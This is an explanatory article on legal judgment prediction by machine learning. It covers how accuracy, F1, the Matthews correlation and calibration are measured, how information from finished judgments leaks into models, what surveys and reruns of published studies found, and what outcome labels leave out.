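# Reliability and validity of machine-learning legal judgment prediction

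## What legal judgment prediction is and how its accuracy is measured

Legal judgment prediction (LJP) is the use of a model, built from past cases or from text, to output an outcome for a court case or a probability of that outcome. The model can be a formula with a couple of dozen weights, a neural network, or a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. The court can be the US Supreme Court, a British employment tribunal or a Chinese criminal court. Lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists have all worked on the problem but have not always meant the same thing by "prediction", which affects how to interpret a claim that a system is 90% accurate.

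People involved in a lawsuit act on forecasts, usually informal ones. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a plaintiff deciding whether to file, a defendant weighing a settlement offer, counsel advising on a motion, an insurer setting a reserve, and a litigation funder (an investor who pays for someone else's lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds) pricing a claim. Jacob de Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022) point out in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* that a judge may also want to know whether a higher court would overrule the decision.

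Potential users of a prediction system have different documents at different times. Someone considering a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has their own account of events and perhaps the rulings of their national courts, in their own language. A law firm has its written submissions. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) argue in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that developers should train and test a system on the documents its users will have when they need a prediction. Few developers do this.

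Prediction systems differ in the data they use. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, used coded variables from a database in which experts have recorded up to 240 facts about each US Supreme Court case, such as the issue, the court it came from and the type of petitioner. Most recent systems use text. Cui, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction*, sort the usual texts into the plaintiff's pleas, the facts as the judge summarises them from the evidence, and the courtroom debate. Solomonic's *Claim Forecast Analysis*, a commercial service, looks for patterns in historical litigation data and, by the company's description, does not analyse pleadings, evidence, legal arguments or the merits.

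The predicted output also varies. Feng, Li and Ng's survey *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) ranks six prediction tasks from easiest to hardest: whether the law was violated, what the court decided (affirm or reverse, for instance), which crime to charge, which articles of law the defendant broke, which articles the plaintiff will allege, and how long the prison term will be. Prison terms are hardest because the terms for several crimes are not simply added together. Katz and colleagues predict each justice's vote and then count the votes. Lera and colleagues predict one of three outcomes: plaintiff win, plaintiff loss or settlement. Most studies predict simpler outputs. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* found that 96% of the judgment-prediction studies it covered used classification, typically a choice between two verdicts.

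Studies need a rule for what counts as a loss. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) gave the people labelling their tribunal cases a guide that separates losses on the merits from losses on procedural grounds, and treats a loss as being on the merits when the judgment gives no basis. Lera and colleagues put both kinds of loss in one category. Accuracy on "losses" can therefore refer to different outcomes in different studies.

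### From right-to-counsel cases to language models

In 1957 the political scientist Fred Kort published a mathematical analysis of US Supreme Court cases about a defendant's right to a lawyer. Hans Baade, in his *Foreword* (1963) to a symposium, called it the pioneering study. Cui and colleagues describe work from that decade that used only 26 factual elements, with 14 cases for fitting the model and 14 for testing it. In 1963 the lawyer Reed Lawlor set out in the *American Bar Association Journal* what computers could do to analyse and predict decisions, a year after the advocate Frederick Wiener had dismissed the idea there as "Nonsense Cubed". That same year the Court, in *Gideon v. Wainwright*, overruled the precedent that had governed the right-to-counsel cases. Kort's method had not indicated this. Lawlor's, which modelled each justice separately, had indicated an overruling by five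 votes to four, but the actual vote was unanimous. By 1974 Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard were using what McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, counts as machine learning: the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts a new case from the decided cases most similar to it. In the 1990s researchers applied neural networks to construction disputes, while De Mulder and Combrink-Kuiters (1996) extracted factors from old verdicts by hand and found it extremely time-consuming. Text models removed most of that labour. The best-known early one, by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues in 2016, used the wording of Strasbourg judgments to choose between "violation" and "no violation" with 79% accuracy, and *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* still uses it as the typical example of a predictive system. Research then moved mostly to transformers, the neural networks on which language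 models are built, and after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 legal technology companies began to build on the GPT models directly.

The nearest-neighbour rule is an old idea that is still useful. In the 2026 study by Lera and colleagues, the strongest signal is the plaintiffs' win rate in the most similar earlier cases, with a language model preparing the comparison.

### Forecasting and classification

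Outcome forecasting means predicting a decision that the court has not yet made, using information that exists before the decision. Outcome classification means identifying the known outcome of a decided case from text written with or after the judgment. Machine-learning researchers commonly call both "prediction", because in their vocabulary a model predicts whenever it labels an example it has not seen, even if the text it is given already states the outcome.

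Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish forecasting from two forms of classification. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a judgment, and outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting judgments by outcome using their other passages.

Research on the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg includes both classification and forecasting. A model that identifies the outcome from the "facts" section of the Court's final judgments is classifying. The best such model that Medvedeva and McBride report has an F1 score of 0.92 (F1 is explained below; 1 is perfect). The Court also publishes summaries of some complaints soon after receiving them, long before it rules. Models that used these summaries were forecasting, and their best F1 score was 0.64. Even these forecasts come too late to help someone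 decide whether to apply, because the summary exists only once the Court has taken up the application. They could still help with a decision to settle.

The facts make such a difference because they are the ones the court accepted and thought relevant, in words the judge chose while knowing the result. Using them is a case of leakage, which means the model receives information that would not exist, or would not be available, when somebody needs the prediction. Leakage can happen in other ways, and experiments described later block these one at a time. For instance, a language model's training data may include information about the decision. This is the standing worry about backtests, in which a model predicts past events as if they had not yet happened.

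### Reliability, validity and reproducibility

Reliability is whether a procedure gives the same result when repeated. Validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures, here the ability to predict decisions. Reproducibility is whether other people can obtain a published result from the same data and code. Katz and colleagues released all their data and code, and wrote that many models behind Supreme Court forecasts are hard to formalise or reproduce.

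A legal judgment prediction system can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. For example, a program could read the facts as employment tribunals set them out in their judgments, and predict a loss whenever it finds the words "claimant failed to". *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* (Steffek, 2026) gives this phrase as an example of the shortcuts a model can learn for predicting losses. The program would give the same answers on every run, and another laboratory could use the code to reproduce the published accuracy exactly. The accuracy may even be good, because a judge explaining a defeat tends to write down what the claimant failed to do. But the program would be useless on the papers in a pending claim, because nobody has yet found that the claimant failed to do anything, so the phrase is missing or means something else.

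A test can also be valid but unreliable. Testing a model on 14 future cases would be valid in design, but one more or one fewer correct prediction would change the accuracy by about seven percentage points, and a second batch of 14 might give a quite different figure.

### The measures, on one hundred appeals

Suppose the petitioner (the party who brought the appeal) wins 66 of 100 appeals and the respondent wins 34. These proportions are realistic. Katz and colleagues report that the US Supreme Court reversed the lower court in 63% of cases over the 35 terms before their study, and that the common wisdom among lawyers was to "always guess Reverse".

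The base rate is how often the more common outcome occurs. In these appeals it is 66%, so always guessing that outcome would be 66% accurate.

Now suppose a model gets 50 of the 66 wins right and 22 of the 34 losses.

| | Petitioner won | Respondent won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picked petitioner | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Model picked respondent | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers: 50 plus 22, or 72%. That is six points better than knowing nothing.

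Precision and recall are calculated separately for each outcome. When the model predicts a win for the petitioner, it is right 50 times out of 62, a precision of 0.81. It finds 50 of the 66 petitioners who won, a recall of 0.76. For respondents, precision is 22 out of 38, or 0.58, and recall is 22 out of 34, or 0.65. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. It is 0.78 for petitioners and 0.61 for respondents. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the outcomes, here about 0.70.

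Always guessing "petitioner" has a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1 on petitioners, which gives an F1 of 0.80. Its F1 on respondents is 0 because it never predicts that outcome, so its macro-F1 is about 0.40. On petitioners alone, the constant guess beats the model, 0.80 to 0.78, so a paper that reported F1 only for the more common outcome would wrongly rank the constant guess first. Micro-F1, which pools all the cases before calculating, doesn't solve this problem because it equals accuracy when each case has one label. Feng and colleagues explain that researchers usually prefer macro-F1 because their datasets are often very lopsided and micro-averaging favours the common labels.

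The Matthews correlation coefficient treats the predictions and the results as two columns of yes and no and asks how closely they move together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. Multiply the two correct cells, subtract the product of the two wrong ones, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(50 × 22 − 12 × 16) ÷ √(62 × 38 × 66 × 34) = 908 ÷ 2,299 ≈ 0.395

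The model's predictions therefore have a correlation of about 0.40 with the outcomes. The constant guess has a correlation of 0 by convention, because its formula divides zero by zero. For comparison, Medvedeva and McBride cite 0.37 for the Brazilian appeals study by Jacob de Menezes-Neto and Clementino.

Over 100 cases, the model correctly predicts 22 that the constant guess gets wrong, but misses 16 that the constant guess gets right. Luck could easily produce that margin in so few cases, but it is much less likely to produce a correlation of 0.40. It is reasonable to conclude that the model's predictions carry some information about the outcomes, but it is far from certain that they are more accurate than the constant guess.

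Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the user. Steffek advises looking at precision when a false positive would do serious harm and at recall when a false negative would. A funder who backs only the appeals the model marks as wins will win 81% of them, compared with 66% for backing every appeal, but will turn away 16 that would have won. Precision and recall can differ widely in real models. When the model in Lera and colleagues' study predicts a plaintiff win, it is right 77% of the time, but it identifies only 40% of the filings from cases that plaintiffs won. For filings from settled cases, its recall is 84% and its precision is 57%.

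That model's overall accuracy is 61%, lower than the 72% in the example. But it chooses among three outcomes, and always guessing the most common one would be right only 45% of the time, so it beats the base rate by 16 points rather than six. The base rate can also change over time. From 1816 to 2015 the Supreme Court mostly affirmed, and always guessing "Reverse" would have been right in only about 40% of cases. Katz and colleagues therefore compared their model with a stronger baseline, which guesses the most common outcome of the previous ten terms. The baseline was right 67.5% of the time and their model 70.2%.

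### Calibration

Accuracy counts a correct forecast made at 51% the same as one made at 99%. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Of all the appeals to which a model gives a 70% chance, about 70% should succeed. Calibration matters most to people who multiply the probability by a sum of money, such as insurers and litigation funders. In the study by Lera and colleagues, forecasts that gave a plaintiff win more than a 90% chance were right 97% of the time, and those that gave a loss more than a 90% chance were right 95% of the time, which is close to the stated probabilities. Only one forecast in twenty was that confident, and accuracy fell to around one half in the middle of the range. These percentages count filings rather than lawsuits, so a case with ten filings counts ten times as much as a case with one. If 66 of 100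 appeals succeed, a forecaster who gives each a 66% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a strong appeal from a hopeless one.

### Random and chronological splits

To test a model, researchers hold back some cases and train it on the rest. A random split mixes the years, so a model may train on cases decided in 2015 and be tested on one from 2008. A chronological split trains on earlier cases and tests on later ones, as in real forecasting. Katz and colleagues retrain their model at the start of each Supreme Court term, so it predicts January's cases from what was known before October. Lera and colleagues train on the 80% of cases that began earliest and test on the remaining 20%. This leaves a small gap, because some training cases may have ended after the first test cases began. They partly close it by comparing each new lawsuit only with similar ones that were already resolved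 when it began.

The choice of split matters because of temporal drift, the loss of accuracy when courts, laws, cases or language have changed since the training period. Sidney Ulmer warned in *Quantitative Analysis of Judicial Processes* (1963) that "time, place, and circumstance are crucial" in predicting judges. The right-to-counsel cases show how a random split can hide the problem. A model trained on a random half of the decisions from before and after *Gideon* will learn the new rule from the later cases in that half and classify the other later cases quite well. A model trained only on decisions from before 1963, the only ones Kort had, will keep applying a precedent the Court has overruled.

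## What surveys of the published studies found

Most published studies of legal judgment prediction classify cases that courts have already decided. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that set out to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7%, describe models tested on information that existed before the decision. Seven of the 12 used text and five used other data, such as coded facts about each case. Three more papers might qualify, but their data are private, so Medvedeva and McBride could not tell whether all the information predated the judgments. Including them would raise the share to 9%.

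The 12 papers report accuracy between 56% and 79%, while many of the rest report more than 90%. Sulea and colleagues reported 99% for French courts, and Quemy and Wrembel 98% for the Strasbourg court, compared with about 70% for the US Supreme Court. The gap is more likely due to the highest-scoring models reading text from finished judgments, which the Supreme Court models did not, than to French litigation being much easier to predict.

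### The 171 papers

Medvedeva and McBride searched for English-language papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that reported experiments on court decisions, excluding decisions by other bodies such as the World Intellectual Property Organization. They name no databases or search terms, and they expect to have missed some papers. They sorted the papers by checking each one's description of its data to see whether a user could have had the test material before the judgment. Their sorting considered only the test material because developers can reasonably train a model on finished judgments if they test it on documents available before the judgment. The full list is online, with the data and scores for each paper.

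The 12 papers that passed cover nine courts:

| Cases | What the model used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights (two papers) | The Court's summary of a pending complaint | 75% accuracy, then 65–68% in a follow-up |
| German tax appeals | The lower court's decision | F1 of 0.57 |
| Brazilian federal appeals | The lower court's decision | Matthews correlation of 0.37 |
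| US class actions | The plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| Motions in civil lawsuits | Complaint documents | 61% accuracy |
| Cases argued in written briefs | The briefs | Matthews correlation of 0.48 |
| US Supreme Court (two papers) | Variables coded by experts | 70% accuracy |
| US Supreme Court | Coded variables and oral argument | 74% accuracy |
| Asylum claims | Case data, weather and news trends | Up to 79% accuracy |
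| Damages after fatal car accidents | Details of the parties, including income and debt | No score in the survey |

These results are hard to rank. They use three different measures, and Medvedeva and McBride do not give the base rate for each court, so it is unclear whether the 67% on class actions is better than always guessing the most common outcome. For the Supreme Court, 70% is only slightly better than the baseline that Katz and colleagues used. The documents also have gaps. Complaints and briefs usually give one side's account, and models that use lower-court decisions cover only the cases that somebody appealed.

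The 156 papers that failed do not all perform the same task. An earlier review of 27 papers by Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguished forecasting from identifying an outcome and from categorising judgments by outcome. Identification and categorisation can both be useful if nobody mistakes them for forecasting. For example, in *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues tried to find eviction cases among published Dutch judgments and record how each one ended, which researchers had been doing by hand. The finished judgment is the right input for that task. But Medvedeva and McBride think that describing the task correctly would not fix most of the 156 papers, because those papers present their systems as useful to lawyers, who can learn the outcome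 of a decided case by reading the judgment.

Medvedeva and McBride's count has some weaknesses. If a paper misdescribed its data, they would have put it in the wrong group. They report no check by a second reader, and Medvedeva co-wrote two of the seven text papers that passed. Their search also missed everything published only in Chinese, although 78 of the 171 papers are about Chinese courts, more than about any other country's.

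The count measures how many researchers used unsuitable test data, but not how much worse their models would do on suitable data. The most direct evidence Medvedeva and McBride cite of this drop comes from the Strasbourg court, where the best F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.64. The drop could be larger or smaller in other courts.

The count also stops before most of the work on large language models. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, wrote that research on judgment prediction has grown rapidly since those models arrived. She found the same fault in many newer systems that give legal reasoning along with an outcome, because they explain decisions using facts that became available only after the decision. This is an expert's reading of selected papers, not a new count.

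### What somebody rerunning a study would lack

Studies of judgment prediction often leave out at least one thing a researcher needs to rerun them: the data, the code, the list of training and test cases, the rule for labelling outcomes or the formula for the score.

Legal text researchers have become better at sharing data and code. *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain* (2023), a continually updated survey, grades nearly 1,000 papers by what they make available. The share with properly documented code and data rose from 4% in 2013 to 46% in 2022. More recently, over half of the papers have come with code and three quarters with a dataset. Sharing code makes a large difference to whether others can reproduce a paper's results. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) uses success rates from an earlier study of AI papers in general, in which other researchers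 could reproduce 33% of papers that shared only data and 86% of those that shared both data and code.

Bagherian-Marandi and colleagues (2021) predicted the outcome of construction disputes using variables that included the value of the claim. Medvedeva and McBride could not tell whether this was the sum the claimant first asked for, which a forecaster would know, or a sum that emerged during the proceedings, which would be leakage. Because the data are private, other researchers cannot repeat the experiment or check whether it was a forecast.

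Researchers may also not know how a sample was put together. The 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues used 584 Strasbourg judgments, and according to *The Judge Variable* (2025), critics soon objected to its small sample and lack of reproducibility. O'Sullivan and Beel noted in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) that only 80 of the 584 cases concerned Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, although most of the Court's judgments involve that article. The Court's database did not allow bulk downloads, so each team wrote its own collection tool, and another team admitted that its "rather crude" tool might have missed some cases. Anyone collecting the judgments again would get a different set and could not tell whether a change in the score came from the model or the cases.

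Outcomes need a labelling rule even when the court's ruling is clear. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases first, and some then go to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which may rule differently. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) considers which ruling a model should learn and uses the Grand Chamber's. Another team could reasonably use the Chamber's, since that is the ruling in most cases. The two teams would then train on different labels wherever the rulings differ, even with the same documents.

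### One benchmark, several tests

A benchmark is a public dataset on which teams test their models to compare scores. The largest for judgment prediction is CAIL2018, a collection of Chinese criminal cases. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it from 5.7 million documents on the official website for Chinese judgments. They kept 2,676,075 cases, using the description of the facts in each judgment as the input and the articles of law, the charge and the prison term as the answers. They removed every case with more than one defendant, as well as charges and articles that appeared fewer than 30 times. A high score on CAIL2018 therefore doesn't show that a model can predict judgments in joint trials or for rare crimes.

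Teams that use CAIL2018 do not all test on the same cases. Xiao and colleagues trained on 1,710,856 randomly chosen cases and tested on the other 965,219. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) randomly splits the collection again, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (2024) drops cases with fewer than ten meaningful words and uses two subsets, one with 26,749 test cases and one with 185,120. A researcher who knows only that a team tested on CAIL2018 would not know which cases were in the test set, and would also need the code that made the split if it was random.

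The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Xiao and colleagues tried three simple models on predicting the charge:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-precision | Macro-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 97.6% | 37.0% | 21.4% |
| FastText | 94.3% | 50.9% | 39.7% |
| Support vector machine | 94.0% | 73.9% | 56.2% |

The macro columns weight every charge equally, however rare. The neural network has the best accuracy but the worst macro scores, because the ten most common charges cover 79% of the cases and a model can achieve high accuracy by recognising those. Accuracy alone would not show that, for the average charge, the network finds about one in five of the cases.

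Prison terms are even harder to compare. Xiao and colleagues report 78.2% accuracy for the neural network, but they do not say how they grouped the terms into classes, and a rerun could not reproduce the figure without knowing that. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of CAIL2018*, describe a competition on the same collection that scored prison terms in another way. The organisers took the difference between the logarithms of the true and predicted terms, each in months plus one:

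d = |log(true term + 1) − log(predicted term + 1)|

A prediction earned full marks if d was at most 0.2, 0.8 of a mark if it was at most 0.4, and so on down to zero when d was above 1. With natural logarithms, predicting 15 months for a sentence of 12 gives a d of about 0.21 and earns 0.8. Predicting 144 months for a sentence of 120 gives about 0.18 and earns full marks, although it is off by two years. The best team in the competition's final table scored 77.70, which is close to 78.2% accuracy in number but measures something different.

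CAIL2018 and two other well-known benchmarks have the fault that Medvedeva and McBride found in most of the papers, because their input includes facts from the finished judgment. The other two are LexGLUE, a set of legal language tasks in English that includes Strasbourg cases, and the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC). Medvedeva and McBride argue that once a research community adopts such a benchmark, other researchers, lawyers and policymakers take its scores as evidence about how well models predict undecided cases.

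### How far the numbers moved in reruns

*Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) reports one of the few real reruns of a judgment-prediction study. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling published the original experiment in 2020. Their model was a support vector machine, which learns a weight for each word or short phrase and adds up the weights to choose between two outcomes. The rerun used the same settings on the same 3,133 cases, and then on ECHR-OD, a larger and newer collection of Strasbourg judgments. Both tests used ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split the cases into ten parts and test the model on each part after training it on the other nine. Half of the cases in each set were violations, so guessing would score 50%.

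| Convention article | Original accuracy | Rerun, same cases | Rerun, larger collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (life) | 73 | 72.6 | 68.0 |
| 3 (torture) | 80 | 80.1 | 64.5 |
| 5 (liberty) | 71 | 75.0 | 65.6 |
| 6 (fair trial) | 80 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| 8 (private and family life) | 72 | 70.6 | 68.1 |
| 10 (expression) | 61 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| 11 (assembly) | 83 | 82.5 | 65.4 |
| 13 (effective remedy) | 83 | 83.3 | 80.4 |
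| 14 (discrimination) | 75 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

On the same cases, the rerun's accuracy was within about one and a half percentage points of the original for seven of the nine articles, and the largest difference was four points, so the result is reproducible. On the larger collection, average accuracy across the nine articles fell from 76.0% to 69.7%. Steging and colleagues call the accuracies "generally slightly lower", but accuracy fell by more than 15 points for Articles 3 and 11. Chance could explain much of the fall for Article 11, which had only 104 cases in the larger collection after balancing, but it is a much less plausible explanation for Article 3, which had 1,326.

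*Predicting judicial decisions* (Visentin, Nardotto and O'Sullivan, 2019) repeated the experiments of the 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues with a more reliable statistical method, and improved the accuracy by combining several classifiers. But *The Judge Variable* reports that similar methods were consistently less accurate on larger datasets. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, for instance, averaged about 75% over nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, against 79% in the original study. Neural networks trained on about 11,000 cases later reached 82%, but studies with 20,000 cases reported more modest results.

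A rerun in a related field, legal case retrieval, also produced lower scores than those published. Legal case retrieval means finding the earlier cases relevant to a new one. *A Reproducibility Study of Graph-Based Legal Case Retrieval* (2025) reports a rerun of a system called CaseLink on two years of data from a standard competition. Its scores were 5.4 to 7.2 points below the published ones on the 2022 data and 3.8 to 11.7 points below on the 2023 data, depending on the measure. Two older systems closely matched their published scores on the 2022 data, so the rerun itself probably did not cause CaseLink's lower scores on that data.

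Earlier Strasbourg studies had either used no separate test set or used one with unrealistic proportions of violations. O'Sullivan and Beel trained models for 12 articles on balanced data, then tested them on cases with the historical share of violations. The models were right 68.83% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome for each article was right 86.68% of the time and did better than the models on nine of the 12 articles.

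The comparison slightly disadvantages the models because they were trained on data in which half the cases were violations, while about nine in ten Article 6 cases end in a violation. Always guessing a violation takes advantage of that high rate. A model that also used the past violation rate might have done better. Still, the models were less accurate than the constant guess even though they were given the procedure and facts sections of finished judgments, which should have made the task easier.

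### Four design choices

Steging and colleagues also used the Strasbourg cases to measure how much a score depends on choices researchers make before training. They varied the performance measure, the parts of the judgment the model reads, and the breadth and years of the training cases. They ran each experiment with four kinds of model: a support vector machine, naive Bayes (which combines the separate evidence of each word), a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and BERT, an early transformer.

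They recommend measuring performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient. In the full ECHR-OD collection, 81.55% of the cases are violations. A program that always answers "violation" would have an accuracy of 81.55% and an F1 score of 89.83%, which is better than the best published model they list, but a Matthews correlation of 0.

They also report that the Matthews correlation ranks their four models differently from accuracy on most articles, but this seems to come from an error in one table. In each row of correlations, the figure for all articles together is in the Article 2 column, and every other figure is one column too far to the right. Another table in the paper has the figures in the right places. With the columns corrected, the two measures rank the models identically in eight of the ten columns, and in the other two they only swap models that are almost tied on accuracy.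 This is expected because, with equal numbers of each outcome, the Matthews correlation is roughly twice the accuracy, minus one. On Article 6, for example, the support vector machine's accuracy of 76.8% implies a correlation of about 0.54, and the reported figure is 0.538. The recommendation still holds for data with unequal numbers of each outcome.

Results varied widely depending on which parts of the judgment the model read. On Article 8, the support vector machine had a correlation of 0.20 when it read only the procedure section, which describes the steps from the application to the judgment, and 0.36 when it read the facts. On Article 6, the figures were 0.44 and 0.55. Adding the procedure to the facts improved results on some articles and worsened them on others. Steging and colleagues left out the Court's legal arguments and its ruling, but they acknowledge that even the facts section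 may contain information from after the case began, since the Court publishes the whole text with its judgment.

One test of breadth compared a generalist model, trained on cases about every article, with a team of nine specialists, each trained on a single article. The team predicted "violation" if any specialist did. The generalist did better with three of the four kinds of model, and when both used naive Bayes, they tied. With support vector machines, the generalist's correlation was 0.37 and the team's was 0.28. With random forests, the figures were 0.36 and 0.15. The specialists had to judge cases outside their own article, where their predictions were close to random, and a single wrong "violation" was enough to decide the team's answer.

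The support vector machines, each specialising in one article, together got 18,224 of 20,500 predictions right, or 89%. Always predicting a violation would have been right 91% of the time, and the models wrongly predicted one in 1,138 of the 1,761 cases that had none. Steging and colleagues then added some cases from other articles, labelled "no violation", to each model's training data. This improved three kinds of model but not naive Bayes, which still predicted a violation in 99.5% of cases, with an accuracy of 91.2% and a correlation of 0.05.

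The last experiment used Article 6 cases. For each year from 1979 to 2022, Steging and colleagues trained one model only on earlier cases and another on the same number of cases drawn at random from before and after that year. The average correlations, first over all the years and then from 2000 onwards, were:

| Model | Random, 1979–2022 | Past only, 1979–2022 | Random, 2000–2022 | Past only, 2000–2022 |
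|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Random forest | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| BERT | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Across all the years, training on randomly chosen cases rather than past ones inflated the scores of the random forest and especially BERT. Since 2000 the gap has been small. Naive Bayes did better when trained on past cases, both across all the years and since 2000. Results for the early years vary a lot because there are few cases. Steging and colleagues also varied how far back the training cases went, from five years to 35, but this made little difference, with the support vector machine's correlation staying between 0.37 and 0.40. They take this as a sign that the Court's reading of Article 6 has been fairly stable, and they warn that the result could differ where a court overturns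 its precedents.

### The case for benchmarks

Public benchmarks made much of this checking possible. Steging and colleagues could measure the fall on newer cases because ECHR-OD is public and its maintainers update it every month. Their code is public too. CAIL2018 was the first large public dataset for judgment prediction, and the competition built on it drew 601 teams from 269 organisations. All of them worked on the same cases with the same scoring formula, which is a large improvement on reporting results from private datasets that nobody else can check.

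The CAIL2018 competition also included a safeguard that many later studies lack. After the teams had confirmed their final models, the organisers tested them on 35,922 newly published cases, so nobody could have adjusted a model to fit those cases. The overview paper's introduction lists the best scores on the three tasks as 90.62, 87.91 and 78.22 without naming the test set, while the scores calculated from its table for the new cases are at most 89.9, 87.0 and 77.7. If the introduction's figures come from the earlier stage, the best scores fell by less than a point on the new cases. The competition's test was sound on chronology, but it did not prevent leakage, because the models' input was still the facts as written in the judgments.

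The strongest argument for these collections is that they test legal knowledge rather than foresight. A model that has to name the crime and the article of law from the facts as the court found them is doing roughly what a law student does in an exam. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) treats them this way, grouping judgment-prediction datasets such as CAIL2018 with legal examinations as tests of a model's legal knowledge and overall task performance. The court's own statement of the facts is a reasonable input for that purpose. But the argument does not support using the score as evidence that a system can forecast. Medvedeva and McBride know of no research in which a better benchmark score led to better results in real use, and the Strasbourg comparison suggests the opposite.

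Researchers in language processing have started to make similar complaints. In *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) write that convenient datasets contain assumptions, noise and biases, and that researchers pay too much attention to benchmark scores from which they learn little. In a position paper, *Legal Judgment Prediction: A Reflection on the State of the Art*, Feng, Li and Ng (2026) accept that the field has made significant progress over the past decade, but argue that most research aims to improve performance on standard datasets, with little thought for the field's long-term advancement. Their 2022 survey presented the field's milestones and promising research directions, and they now ask researchers to think beyond performance metrics.

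Some teams have begun to change the benchmarks. The 2023 study that split CAIL2018 at random also tested its models on CJO22, which contains Chinese cases from after 2022, because its language models were trained on text collected up to September 2021. This removes the risk that the training text covered the test cases, but the descriptions of the facts still come from judgments.

*Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) introduces LFPBench, a dataset that starts from the evidence, so a model has to predict which facts the court will find before it predicts the judgment. In the experiments, judgment prediction depended heavily on this step, and the best models of the time had trouble with it.

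## Which parts of judging can be formalised, and what a prediction tells a lawyer or judge

To train or test a prediction model, researchers reduce each court case to an input and a label. The label usually leaves out part of what the court decided, and the input often includes facts that the court had to settle.

### What a label leaves out

A claimant may win on one claim and lose on another, or win every claim and receive little money. Many cases also end before a court reaches the merits. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) reports that in 2019 the European Court of Human Rights received 44,500 applications, declared 38,480 inadmissible and delivered 2,187 judgments. Some of those decisions dealt with applications from earlier years, but on average the Court rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible. A dataset of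 judgments labelled "violation" or "no violation" therefore leaves out the most common result, and a model trained on it cannot predict that result.

The labels also lose information about cases that do reach judgment. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) note that a judge can find a violation only of the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the lawyer chooses to claim under. Each article therefore has three possible outcomes: positive (the lawyer claimed a violation and the judge agreed), negative (the lawyer claimed one and the judge disagreed) and null (nobody claimed one). The usual label is 1 for a positive outcome and 0 for the other two.

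Suppose a dataset covers 14 articles, and an applicant complains under Articles 6, 8 and 13 but wins only on Article 6. The label has a 1 for Article 6 and 0s for the other thirteen. Two of those 0s are for claims the applicant lost and eleven are for articles that never came up, so a model trained on this label cannot learn to distinguish them.

Valvoda and colleagues extracted the claims from the judgments and tested how well models predicted positive and negative outcomes. A standard classifier's best F1 score was 75.06 out of 100 on positive outcomes and 10.09 on negative ones, where random guessing scored 11.12. These scores came from versions built on different language models, and the version that scored 75.06 on positive outcomes scored 6.62 on negative ones. A shortage of negative examples does not explain the gap, because the training data for Article 13 had more negative outcomes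 (1,197) than positive ones (1,031), yet the simple classifiers predicted no negative outcomes correctly.

They then built a model that predicts the claims as well as the outcomes, and combines them:

P(claim rejected) = P(article claimed) × (1 − P(violation, if claimed))

If the model gives a 0.9 chance that the lawyer claims an article was violated and a 0.7 chance that such a claim succeeds, the probability of a violation is 0.63, of a rejected claim 0.27, and of no claim 0.10. This model raised F1 on negative outcomes to 24.01, which is still low. Valvoda and colleagues attribute the gain to enforcing the link between claims and outcomes, and say the model has not learned anything about the law itself.

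They suspect that negative outcomes are hard to predict because a judge who rejects a claim usually has to show why it differs from an earlier successful case. In *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, religious parents who caned their children complained when the state put the children in foster care. The facts resemble an earlier case against Switzerland that also involved religion, alleged violence and state intervention, and in which the Court found a violation. But the legally relevant comparison is with a German case in which the state had protected a child from quarrelling parents. The Court found no violation in that case or in *Wetjen*. The best simple classifiers got *Wetjen* wrong, and the model that also predicted claims got it right.

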